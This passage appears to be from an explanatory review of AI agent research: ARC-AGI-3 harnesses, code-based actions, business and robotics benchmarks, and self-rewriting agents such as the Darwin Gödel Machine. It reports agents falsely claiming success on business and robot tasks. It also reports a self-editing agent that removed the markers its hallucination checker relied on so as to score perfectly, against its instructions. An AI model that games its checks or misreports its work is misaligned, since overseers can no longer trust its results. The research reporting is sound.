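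Astra's notes partly show how it did this. In the game s5i5, where coloured mechanisms change length, it wrote `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, a plan for three changes in order, with numbers standing for the colours. In another game it recorded `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, which gives the time, the player's position, what the player is carrying and its direction. Nobody had given Astra this notation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes similar behaviour in July, when Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. Astra's notes were unusually precise, which left much less room for the vague, partial understanding that had made Opus 4.7 fail in cd82.

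ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness with a sandbox where the model could run its own code. There Astra built a set of tools for each game, including programs that read the board, simulated the rules and searched for a route. In tu93, a maze with guards, it started with `maze_solver.py`, then added `combat_solver.py` when it had to deal with fighting and `patrol_solver.py` when guards began to move. A fourth program, `sync_state.py`, compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

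This is unusually direct evidence of a world model, because Astra wrote its model of the maze in Python, where anyone can read it. Richens and colleagues had to infer an agent's world model from its choices. It is also a clear case of an agent making its own tools, since Astra wrote the solvers that it ran in the coding environment PRO-LONG provided. But ARC Prize warns against comparing these runs with the human results, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

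Astra was efficient in its moves, but the computing was expensive. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### The model or the harness

Astra's two scores came from the same weights and the same games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score to the harness. Its best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7 percent through the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

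The headline is exaggerated. With the standard harness for both models, the score still rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent between July and September, a gain that can't come from the adapter. Retained reasoning isn't enough by itself either. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the easier public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, a large improvement but still far below Astra's result. The adapter keeps the model's earlier reasoning so the model doesn't have to repeat it. It contains no rules, strategies or search program.

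The "none" result is still odd, because a model that does no private reasoning should have little of it to save. Compaction, or something else in the adapter, probably explains more of the improvement in that run. The gap between the harnesses is also larger for some models than for others. Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness but behind it with the adapter, so which model does better depends on the software around it.

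A similar dispute had started at the launch in March. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness that let a model run Python to search the record of its moves, so the model didn't need to hold dozens of screens in its context window. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent with this harness on a variant of one game, TR87. Without it, the model scored 0.25 percent according to Particle News, a news aggregator, and 0.0 percent according to the foundation's paper. On another game, BP35, the model scored zero with or without the harness.

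The foundation drew two conclusions. The first was that the text format didn't cause the model's low scores, since its strong result on TR87 showed that it could read the screens. This seems right. The second was that specially engineered harnesses were a poor measure of progress, because their success didn't carry over to new games. This is too strong. The researchers had built their harness around three other games and hadn't seen TR87, so its success did carry over to at least one unfamiliar game, though not to all of them. The approach has since held up well. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, who led the Duke paper, and co-authors won first place in the foundation's 2026 paper competition for giving a model its complete history and letting it search that history with code.

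By July, independent developers were reporting near-perfect scores on the 25 public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho at 100 percent, Retrodict at 99.9 and baseline1 at 99.0. Tycho and baseline1 build a working copy of each game in code, test it and plan with it. Retrodict makes the agent show that a proposed rule reproduces everything recorded so far before it makes another move. This kind of check would have caught many of the wrong theories in ARC Prize's 160 records. But memory and code execution aren't enough on their own. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that ARC Prize adapted for the games, had both and scored 5.2 percent in May.

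These scores are weak evidence of how well the systems would handle unfamiliar games, because the developers report their own scores and anyone can study the public games before building a system. The foundation released a harness that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves.

ARC Prize's annual competition is a better test of what a harness can add, because it uses hidden games and bars internet access, which rules out the large commercial models. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system, which reached 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran an open Qwen model, compressed to fit on a single graphics card, inside Codex's software. The agent tested its ideas with short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable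 scripts. Good engineering therefore took a fairly small model past the 30.2 percent that Opus 5 had achieved in July with the standard harness, though on a different set of hidden games. Frieder also trained the model further in one version of the system, and attributes the result to many choices working together rather than to any single component.

### For and against a minimal harness

The foundation wants to measure the model's intelligence, and scores from a harness full of game strategies would partly reflect the intelligence of the engineers who wrote it. Chollet made the same argument earlier about programs that solve IQ-test questions. People tested at the test centre get no briefing, and the foundation thinks a future AGI shouldn't need one either. Using the same standard harness for every company's model also makes comparisons simpler. The foundation expects this approach to lose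 little in the long run, because companies tend to build the best general ideas into their models. For example, written step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting method used by outsiders, and OpenAI later trained o1 to do it.

OpenAI objects that a minimal harness is not necessarily neutral. Its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and they keep it in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test that deletes it doesn't measure the system people use. OpenAI had a commercial reason to make this argument, since it published its analysis five days after Opus 5 took the record, but its measurements support the argument. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history nearly tripled the score, while the model wrote only a sixth as much text. The comparison with people also favours OpenAI, because human testers had no notepad but could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

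Chollet largely accepted this. He told The Decoder that general-purpose settings were fair if they were not designed for ARC-AGI-3, were available to anyone, and were clearly reported along with their costs. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both harnesses.

That seems the right solution, because the two scores measure different things. The adapter score is good evidence that a model can discover rules and goals for itself, since the adapter doesn't do this for it. The standard score also depends on whether the model predicts what information it will need later and writes it down in time, and GPT-6.2 Astra still loses 30 points there. A score from a custom harness such as Frieder's measures the whole system. It can support the claim that an LLM makes a good controller for an agent, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model could do with different software around it.

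### What the games leave out

ARC Prize had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and after Astra's result it repeated that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The games are deterministic, so an action that worked once will work again in the same situation. They are also closed, each with a fixed set of rules, one way of winning and a signal when a level is complete.

The hidden games may also be more familiar to the newest models than they were to the models of March. A company could write thousands of similar games and train a model on them, and the foundation thinks its earlier tests lost much of their value this way. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did this with Astra, and the foundation made the hidden games different from the public ones to limit the benefit of such training. But the format has been public since the trial competition in July 2025, when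 the foundation released three games. The results therefore don't meet Chollet's stricter standard, under which developers don't know what kind of task to expect.

The games also don't test whether learning lasts from one game to the next. Astra carries what it learns from one level to the next in its notes and saved reasoning. A person who has played a hundred such games may get better at new ones, but Astra would start its hundred-and-first game with the same abilities it had in the first unless someone gave it its old notes.

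Feedback in real work is often worse than in the games. A player with the wrong theory of ka59 eventually gets stuck, which is a sign that something is wrong. The invoice agent would have got no such signal about a file marked "open". Real tasks may also require ideas that aren't already hidden in the environment. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to test this with ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027.

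## Experiments on code as the way an agent acts

In one ARC-AGI-3 game, GPT-6 Astra wrote a maze solver and used it to find the route. Many agents now work this way outside games too. The model writes a program that performs many steps in a row, and the harness runs it, so the model doesn't have to request each step separately.

### One task with and without code

Suppose a user asks which of four countries has the lowest price for a camera. The agent has three tools: `get_price` returns the price in the local currency, `to_dollars` converts it to dollars, and `add_tax` adds the import tax on goods from that country. Each tool after the first uses the previous tool's result.

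With single tool calls, the model requests the Canadian price, reads it, copies it into a call to `to_dollars`, reads the result and copies that into a call to `add_tax`. That makes three turns per country and twelve for all four. In a thirteenth turn, the model compares the totals and answers. A model that can run code needs only two turns. In the first, it writes this program:

```python
totals = {}
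for country in ["Canada", "Germany", "India", "Japan"]:
    price, currency = get_price("X200 camera", country)
    if price is None:          # not on sale there
        continue
    totals[country] = add_tax(to_dollars(price, currency), country)
print(min(totals, key=totals.get), totals)
```

The harness runs the program and returns the totals, and the model answers in its second turn. With 40 countries, single calls would take 121 turns, while the program would still take two.

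Many current models can make several calls in one turn, which would cut the 121 turns to four: one for all the prices, one for the conversions, one for the taxes and one for the answer. But the model would still have to copy 80 numbers from results into new calls without a mistake, and Sinha and colleagues found that even very simple steps go wrong when a model has to repeat them often enough. The program copies the numbers automatically and skips any country where the camera isn't on sale. A single tool call can't express a loop or a condition, so without code the model has to repeat the steps and check the conditions itself.

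Code also lets the agent use software that nobody set up for it. If the user wanted a chart of the prices, the model could import a plotting package. If `get_price` returned something in an unexpected format, Python would probably stop with an error message identifying the line, and the model could fix the code, as the invoice agent did with its comma. If the user asked the same question every week, the agent could save the program and use it as a new tool.

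### CodeAct and later comparisons

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this approach into a general design called CodeAct. The agent acts on its environment only by writing Python, and it gets back the program's output or an error message. They expected this to suit LLMs because there is a lot of code to train on, whereas someone has to compile examples of tool calls in a special format.

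The experiments compared actions written as code with actions written as JSON (the structured format of the invoice agent's tool calls) or as text in a fixed pattern. The 17 models tested ranged from small versions of Llama 2 to GPT-4. When a task needed just one tool call, code had little advantage. The newest GPT-4 version tested did better with JSON (82.7 percent correct) than with code (76.7 percent).

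The researchers then wrote 82 harder tasks, in areas such as finance, travel planning and web browsing, that typically required several tools. The same model solved 74.4 percent of them with code, 53.7 percent with text and 52.4 percent with JSON, and code took about two fewer turns on average. The often-repeated claim that code raises success by up to 20 percent comes from this result and refers to percentage points, equivalent to 17 more tasks solved than with text. Since the model had been worse at single calls in code, the gain probably came from combining calls.

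Part of the gain may also come from the test's limit of ten turns per attempt, since an agent that needed more turns for the same work was more likely to run out. Weaker models gained little. Code was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models, but no open model solved more than 16 percent of the tasks in any format. Claude Instant solved more tasks with JSON (31.7 percent) than with code (20.7 percent).

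Those models are long out of date. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between November 2024 and July 2026. It used 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. Code did at least as well as JSON for 11 of the models, and those 11 gained 4.3 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra gained the most, at 10.6 points each.

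The other three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost between 20 and 27 points because of a trivial formatting error. They wrote the characters `\n` instead of an actual line break, so any program longer than one line crashed. Because of these three, the average over all 14 models was slightly lower with code (77.0 percent) than with JSON (78.6 percent). Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on a model's generation. That doesn't quite fit, because GPT-5.4-mini had the problem and GPT-5-nano, which is seven months older, didn't.

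Code mattered more when a task required many calls. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every call it needed in tasks with up to 70 lookups, but it began omitting calls at 72 and never made all of them at 100. With code, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol could make 100 calls in either format, so the limit comes from particular models rather than from JSON itself. A task with 48 lookups used 3,535 tokens with code and 5,097 with JSON. Below about 26 lookups, code used more tokens than JSON because it needed longer instructions.

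The functions in this test were stand-ins that only returned their own arguments. One task asked for the circumference of a circle and then for the perimeter of a square with sides of that length. Since the circle function didn't return a circumference, the model had to calculate it in its own program. The study therefore measures whether models write the right calls and can't show how often they would finish a real job.

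In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) asked whether an agent that can run code needs any other tools. They ran Claude Code and Codex in three setups: with their usual tools, with a shell and some tools for reading files, and with a single tool that runs Python and shell commands. The tasks were 100 software repairs and a set of computing jobs. Changing the tools changed the share of tasks solved by less than three percentage points.

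The tools did affect the cost. With the single tool, Claude's computing jobs cost 25 percent less than with the cheapest alternative, and Codex's repairs cost 20 percent less. Claude's repairs cost 14 percent more, though that difference could be due to chance. Without its usual editing tool, Claude had to write a script for every edit to a file. The experiment suggests that specialised editing tools add little to what an agent can do once it has a shell. It doesn't compare code with ordinary tool calls, because all the versions could run shell commands.

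### A few general tools instead of hundreds

Some engineers conclude that an agent needs only a file system, a shell and a few other tools. *From "Everything is a File" to "Files Are All You Need"* (Piskala, 2026) traces the idea to Unix, the operating system that Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie developed at Bell Labs in the early 1970s. At the time, programmers had to learn different commands for disks, terminals and other devices. Unix presented all these devices as files that a program could open, read, write and close. Since every program read and wrote data the same way, users could also chain small programs together, using the output of one as the input of the next.

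Engineers who build agents now face a similar problem. A company may want its agent to use databases, web services, documents and cloud accounts, and engineers often build separate tools for each. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. But a model that can write SQL, the standard language for databases, doesn't need a tool for every kind of query, and one that can write web requests doesn't need a tool for every web service. Piskala quotes the developer Jerry Liu, who thinks an agent with a file system and five to ten tools is at least as general as one with more than 100 MCP tools. Files can also hold the agent's notes, its old conversations and written instructions for particular jobs.

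Piskala concedes that some documents need special software to read, that very large collections need an index, and that some interactions don't resemble files. The paper is an argument from history and offers no measurements.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 729 tasks in three business platforms: ServiceNow (IT support), GitLab (software projects) and ERPNext (general business records). Some agents had ready-made MCP tools, some operated the website through a browser, and some had a shell and a file system and could send requests directly to the platform's programming interface (API). The researchers also built an agent whose only tool could send any request to the API but couldn't run programs or store files. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

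| What the agent could use | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cost | Claude Opus 4.6 | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ready-made tools | 32.9% | $0.51 | 39.2% | $0.58 |
| Web browser | 72.2% | $3.29 | 79.9% | $3.97 |
| Shell and file system | 72.7% | $0.56 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| One general request tool | 73.5% | $0.15 | 79.2% | $0.25 |

The ready-made tools failed mainly because they didn't cover the work. ServiceNow's 83 tools included none for ordering from the catalogue or reading a chart on a dashboard, which helped make 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks impossible. On the 444 tasks that every kind of agent could attempt, Opus solved 60 percent with the ready-made tools and 79 percent with the shell. Even when a suitable tool existed, it often let the agent fill in only some of a record's fields. The agents with ready-made tools did best on ERPNext, which had only seven tools, but these could create,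 read and update any kind of record.

The researchers work for ServiceNow. They used publicly available tool sets without trying to improve them, so better tools would narrow the gap. In the last row of the table, an agent that couldn't run a program did as well as the agent with a shell and cost much less. On these tasks, the benefit came from unrestricted access to the API, and writing programs added almost nothing. Bechard and colleagues expect the shell to matter more when an agent has to filter large amounts of data or update dozens of records in a loop, which their tasks rarely required.

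The file system did let the agent keep what it learned. An agent allowed to save notes and scripts between tasks wrote 38 files, mostly about quirks such as an ERPNext setting that does the opposite of what its name suggests. On ServiceNow, its success rate rose by 3.4 points and its average cost per task fell from $0.78 to $0.44.

However, special tools are easier to control. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an MCP server can grant permission tool by tool and user by user, return results in a guaranteed format and record who did what, while access to a shell is usually all or nothing. Bechard and colleagues accept these advantages but would limit the agent's account instead, for example by letting it read records but not change them. They also found that a narrow set of tools doesn't always contain an agent. In 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent with ready-made tools created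 a script and ran it on the platform's server to reach data that no tool exposed.

### Tasks in a company's business system

Most of Bechard's tasks require only a few requests to one platform. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (April 2026), Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran set harder ones. They created a fictional company in Odoo, a program that businesses use to manage sales, stock, manufacturing and staff. The agent had a shell, a login for the database and simple examples of five types of record. It had no full documentation, so it had to query the system to work out how it was organised.

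In one task, one customer needs 40 office chairs within 7 days on a budget of $12,000, and another needs 30 chairs within 10 days on a budget of $9,000. The agent has to divide the existing stock between them and arrange for the company to make the rest. It also has to buy supplies as cheaply as possible and keep a profit margin of at least 25 percent without raising the list price. A program checks the database to see whether the agent met the constraints, found the best solution, linked the records correctly and followed the company's policies.

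On ten easy tasks, such as creating a sales order or choosing the cheapest vendor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80 percent. Claude and GPT-5 then attempted 20 tasks that ranged from easy to very hard. On tasks of medium difficulty, the agents usually found solutions that worked but cost more than necessary. On the hardest tasks, with at least five decisions and five constraints, they no longer met the constraints. GPT-5's business plans were as good as Claude's or better, but it made more mistakes in its requests to Odoo and scored lower overall.

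Some of the failures were bad planning, but others arose when the agent translated the business problem into code. One policy allowed orders only from American vendors. Odoo stores every vendor's country, so the agent only needed to check that field. Its program instead looked in the vendor's name for words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". This check would have accepted a firm called American Tools in Toronto and rejected Smith & Sons in Ohio. The agent understood the rule but wrote code that checked something else, which Ivanov and colleagues call a lazy heuristic.

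In another task the code was fine, but the agent made up a fact. It had to scrap some circuit boards, and because condensation had damaged them, it decided they must be in a fridge. The company had no fridge location, and the boards were in the warehouse with everything else. The agent searched for the fridge, found nothing and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away.

Agents also failed to follow rules they had been able to read. One gave an employee a schedule with gaps between days off, despite a policy that employees must take them consecutively. In purchasing tasks, agents looked up the required margins and delivery times correctly and then didn't apply them.

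The last type of failure, overconfidence, accompanied all the others. The agents almost always reported success, whether the result was right or wrong. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback the agents received. A misspelled field name produces an error message at once, but Odoo accepts an order from a Canadian vendor as readily as one from an American vendor, because the policy isn't built into the software. The researchers suspect that training makes the problem worse, because models are trained on programming tasks where code that runs without errors usually means success, and may learn to treat the two as the same.

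That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. The study also covers just 20 tasks in one system, with two models from 2025, and has no comparison group of people or agents with specialised tools. Ivanov and colleagues say that people would also struggle with many of the hard tasks without a computer's help. The failures show that a program can run without errors while carrying out the wrong policy, but they therefore can't show that code is a bad way to act in a business. The agent that searched for a fridge would probably have made the same mistake with a ready-made tool called `find_stock`.

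### Programs that control robots

Robots are a harder test of whether coding skill transfers, because a program has to deal with weight, friction and awkward shapes. In problems known as task and motion planning, a robot must decide both what to do and how to move. For example, a robot fetching a blue box from behind a red one has to move the red box first unless its arm can reach around it, so it can't settle the order of its actions without working out the movements.

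Mendez-Mendez (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning*, tested LLMs as parts of PDDLStream, a conventional planning system. In some versions the model chose the sequence of actions, in others it proposed positions for objects or robots, and in others it did both. The conventional software checked every proposal, as in the LLM-Modulo design of Kambhampati and colleagues. The study compared 16 such systems in 13,750 runs, each limited to 300 seconds, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

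Overall, the systems with LLMs solved fewer problems than the conventional planners and took longer. In the domain with the red and blue boxes, models that chose the actions mostly failed, because the written rules didn't specify that the red box was in the way. Giving them the measurements of the scene didn't help, and models that answered quickly began to break the basic rules, such as by trying to pick up an object before moving to it. Every system with an LLM did poorly in a domain where two rovers had to divide up a series of jobs.

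Merler, Li and colleagues reported much better results in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (September 2026) after giving the LLM a different job. A coding agent received a description of a type of task, a simulator to experiment with and a budget of $20. It had to write one program that could solve any problem of that type. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on 100 new problems, with no LLM involved. They did this five times for each of 28 simulated environments, with three models. Conventional planners were available for 16 of the environments. The table shows the average share of problems solved.

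| Method | 16 environments with a planner | All 28 environments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coding agent, GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 86% |
| Coding agent, Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 74% |
| Coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 51% |
| Conventional planners | 47% | – |
| LLMGenPlan, Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 28% |
| One attempt, Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 7% |

The programs also took less computing time than the conventional planners in environments where the number of objects varied. Astra's programs averaged half a second per problem and Opus's averaged 2.1 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for the planners. Engineers had written the planners' rules, movement skills and methods for choosing positions by hand, while the coding agents received none of these.

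The last two rows of the table help explain the difference. In LLMGenPlan, Opus wrote a program, received a standard report on what had gone wrong and revised it, with the same $20 budget. It had the simulator's source code, which the coding agents in the main test did not, but it couldn't run its own experiments and solved far fewer problems. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers switched off Opus's extended reasoning in LLMGenPlan.

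The agents' records show how they used their experiments. In an environment with a robot arm and some shelves, the simulator reported the position of every object but not of the robot's hand. Opus made the arm hold a cube, moved the arm into various poses and worked out the hand's position from the cube's. By adjusting six numbers in its model of the arm, Opus reduced the average error from 39 millimetres to less than 2. In the problem with the boxes, one of Sol's programs kept trying to grasp the nearest blue box. Sol revised the program to go to a second table when a grasp failed, and the program's success rate rose from 15 to 56 percent.

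Merler's environments include the three domains from Mendez-Mendez's study, and Astra's programs solved at least 99 percent of the problems in each. But the difference between the two experiments' results can't be attributed to code alone. Astra is a newer and much stronger model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it did its work in advance, whereas Mendez-Mendez's models had to respond under a 300-second time limit. The best evidence that the method matters is the comparison between the two ways of using Opus.

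The agents still failed at some physical tasks. Astra solved 3 percent of the problems in one sweeping task, 14 percent in a scooping and pouring task, and 43 percent in a task of sorting cubes into bins. The sorting failures came mostly from a wrong guess about the goal rather than from movement. Nobody had told Astra exactly which cube belonged in which bin, so it inferred a rule from the order in which the simulator listed them. That rule worked with four cubes but failed every time with twenty. When Astra could read the source code, which states the correct rule, it solved 95 percent of the sorting problems.

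The experiment also made the agent's work easier than it would be with a real robot, because the simulator reported the exact position of every object and the agent could start again any number of times. Some of the environments were public before the experiment, so the models may have seen related code in training. Merler and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, because the agents revised their programs heavily and found tricks that, as far as the researchers know, no published solution uses. The LLM had also finished its work before the robot moved, so if it was the robot's "brain", it was only while it was writing the program.

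### What code reaches and where feedback is missing

An agent that acts through code can use anything with a programming interface, including databases, files, web services and simulators. Some ordinary software is only partly accessible this way. In ServiceNow, an administrator can act as another user with two clicks in a browser. Bechard's agents tried to do this from the shell. They found what looked like the right address and received a reply indicating success, but nothing happened, because the feature depends on information stored in the browser. They failed every task of this kind. ServiceNow's public API also doesn't cover its drag-and-drop editor for automated workflows.

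The physical world has no such interface, so a robot's program depends on cameras and other sensors. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder this makes tasks for a coding agent, using a benchmark of 1,156 simulated tasks for 47 kinds of robot. On 391 of the harder tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 77 percent when it could read the full state of the simulation and restart without limit. It solved 30 percent when it had only the robot's sensors and normally couldn't restart.

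They then added the missing advantages in separate runs. Astra's success rate rose from 28 percent to 45 percent when it knew the exact position of every object, to 53 percent when it could restart to undo mistakes, and to 68 percent with both. Restarting helped more than knowing the positions, especially in steps that required precision, such as fitting one part into another. The simulation also paused while Astra was thinking. On 54 tasks involving moving objects or opponents, Astra solved 23 with the pauses and 17 without them.

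An agent can sometimes compensate for its slowness by building a faster controller. In one task, agents had to control two humanoid robots in a football match, joint by joint. When given a graphics processor and a reinforcement-learning library, most agents trained a neural network to control the robots. Astra won its match 10–8 this way. Without the processor, Astra wrote the robots' walking motions by hand and lost 3–13. Except in the version with full access to the simulator, only the trained networks won.

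*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer measure of the overconfidence that Ivanov and colleagues saw. It gave agents 25 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, with three attempts at each. The agents worked from ordinary camera images and had to judge for themselves whether they had finished, because the checking software didn't share its results with them. Astra succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts. In its 20 failures, it wrongly claimed success three times and correctly reported failure 14 times. Claude Opus 5 wrongly claimed success in 13 of its 38 failures with one harness and in 11 of 41 with another. These agents recognised failure more often than Ivanov's did, but physical failures such as dropping an object are easier to notice than breaches of company policy.

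Office work can lack the same things the robots lacked. A company rarely has a full copy of its business for an agent to practise on, and the agent can't take back an order once a supplier has shipped the goods. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that perception, the physical world and people's intentions are not code, although a program can store information about them. An agent can learn whether its program works by running it, but not whether the program does what the user meant.

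More checks would help somewhat. A program that checked the vendor's country on every order would have caught the agent that searched for "American" in the vendor's name. But writing that program means correctly translating the company's policy into code, which is the step the agent got wrong, so someone else would have to write the check or at least review it.

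## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own program

A coding agent can edit the source code of its own harness like any other program. Since 2025, several research groups have let agents do this over many rounds to see how much the agents improve.

### Notes, harness and weights

An agent can use code to change three parts of itself. The easiest to change is its collection of notes and tools. Bechard's agent did this when it saved notes on business software, and Astra did it when it wrote a maze solver. An agent can also rewrite its harness, which includes the prompts, the built-in tools, the rules for what stays in the context window and the loop. Finally, it could change its model's weights by writing and running a program that trains the model further.

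According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), changes outside the weights are usually faster to make and easier to reverse. Changing the weights takes longer, but the gains are more stable and can carry over to many tasks.

*Socratic-SWE* (2026) changed a model's weights by training it on software tasks derived from records of the agent's own work. After three rounds, the model's score rose from 42.6 to 50.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on repairing real faults in open-source Python software. A rival method, which rewarded the answer that most attempts produced, ended slightly below its starting score. In both cases the agent helped produce the training material, but researchers designed the training.

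The best-known experiments on self-editing agents rewrite the harness and its tools and leave the weights frozen.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003, as a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for shell commands and one that could only view or overwrite whole files. Each round then had five steps:

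1. The software chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children attempt another 140.
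5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

For a parent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has *n* working children, the chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves 50 percent and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30 percent and has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent. This keeps the system from trying the highest-scoring agent in every round. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

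After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. It could now view selected lines of a file and replace a single piece of text. It also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best one. With these changes, it matched the best open-source agent whose score the SWE-bench team had reproduced.

The researchers also ran versions with one part of the method removed or changed. The table gives each version's best score on the tasks used in the search, including tasks from Polyglot, a test of coding in several programming languages.

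| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row is the most informative because the editor never improved. The original agent still produced an agent that solved 39 percent, so repeated editing and testing was enough for 19 of the 30 points gained. The other 11 points are the evidence that better agents also make better editors. But the full system also cost more. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version with a fixed editor.

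The scores in the table are also slightly inflated, because the agent that scores best out of many on a small set of tasks is partly lucky. On the full Polyglot test, the winning agent solved 30.7 percent of the tasks instead of 38 percent, which is still more than twice the first agent's 14.2 percent.

Some of the improvement carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first harness solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements aren't tied to one model, but their Polyglot results are much less convincing. The harness evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent.

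In a separate experiment, one agent gamed the measure used to score it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result, such as a list of passing tests, without running anything, and the researchers wanted the system to fix this. Their harness added special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. A checker then looked for those markers in the model's own text, where their presence would show that the model had imitated a tool call. The agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The checker could no longer detect invented results, and the original problem remained. The agents couldn't see the checker's code in this case, and gaming was more common when they could.

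### SICA's simpler search

SICA, short for self-improving coding agent, reached a similar score with a simpler search. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, always gave the job of editing to the best agent so far. They ranked agents by a measure that also rewarded low cost and speed:

*U* = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 · (1 − time/300 s).

Cost and time count only up to those limits, and a task that runs out of time gets half its *U*. SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17 to 53 percent over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. The first version could edit a file only by overwriting it, so SICA soon built itself more precise editing tools. In round 9, it added a program that used the structure of Python code to find where a name was defined.

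SICA's scores varied a lot between rounds. It solved 47 percent of the tasks in round 9, 27 percent in round 13 and 53 percent in round 14. With only 50 tasks, the exact peak means little, but the last eight versions all beat the first by at least 10 points, so the overall improvement is clear.

Rewriting the harness helped much less with mathematics and science questions. The o3-mini model alone scored 87 percent on one such test and 79 percent on another, while the first version of the agent averaged 76 percent across both. Later versions added checkers and step-by-step procedures but improved little. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that these additions interrupted reasoning the model already did well.

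### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not change the second step, in which o1 diagnoses a failure using instructions that people wrote for coding. This restriction matters less when the test is also about coding, because an agent that gets better at repairing software probably gets better at repairing itself. Learning to write better poems does not help an agent repair itself.

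In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed the fixed diagnosis. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the program. The meta agent can also rewrite itself, so it can change how it looks for improvements. The models stayed frozen, and in the main experiments people still set the tests and the rule for choosing parents.

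Hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on the full Polyglot coding test, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers then tried two other kinds of work. In paper review, an agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In robotics, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median test score over five runs.

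| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---:|---:|
| First agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
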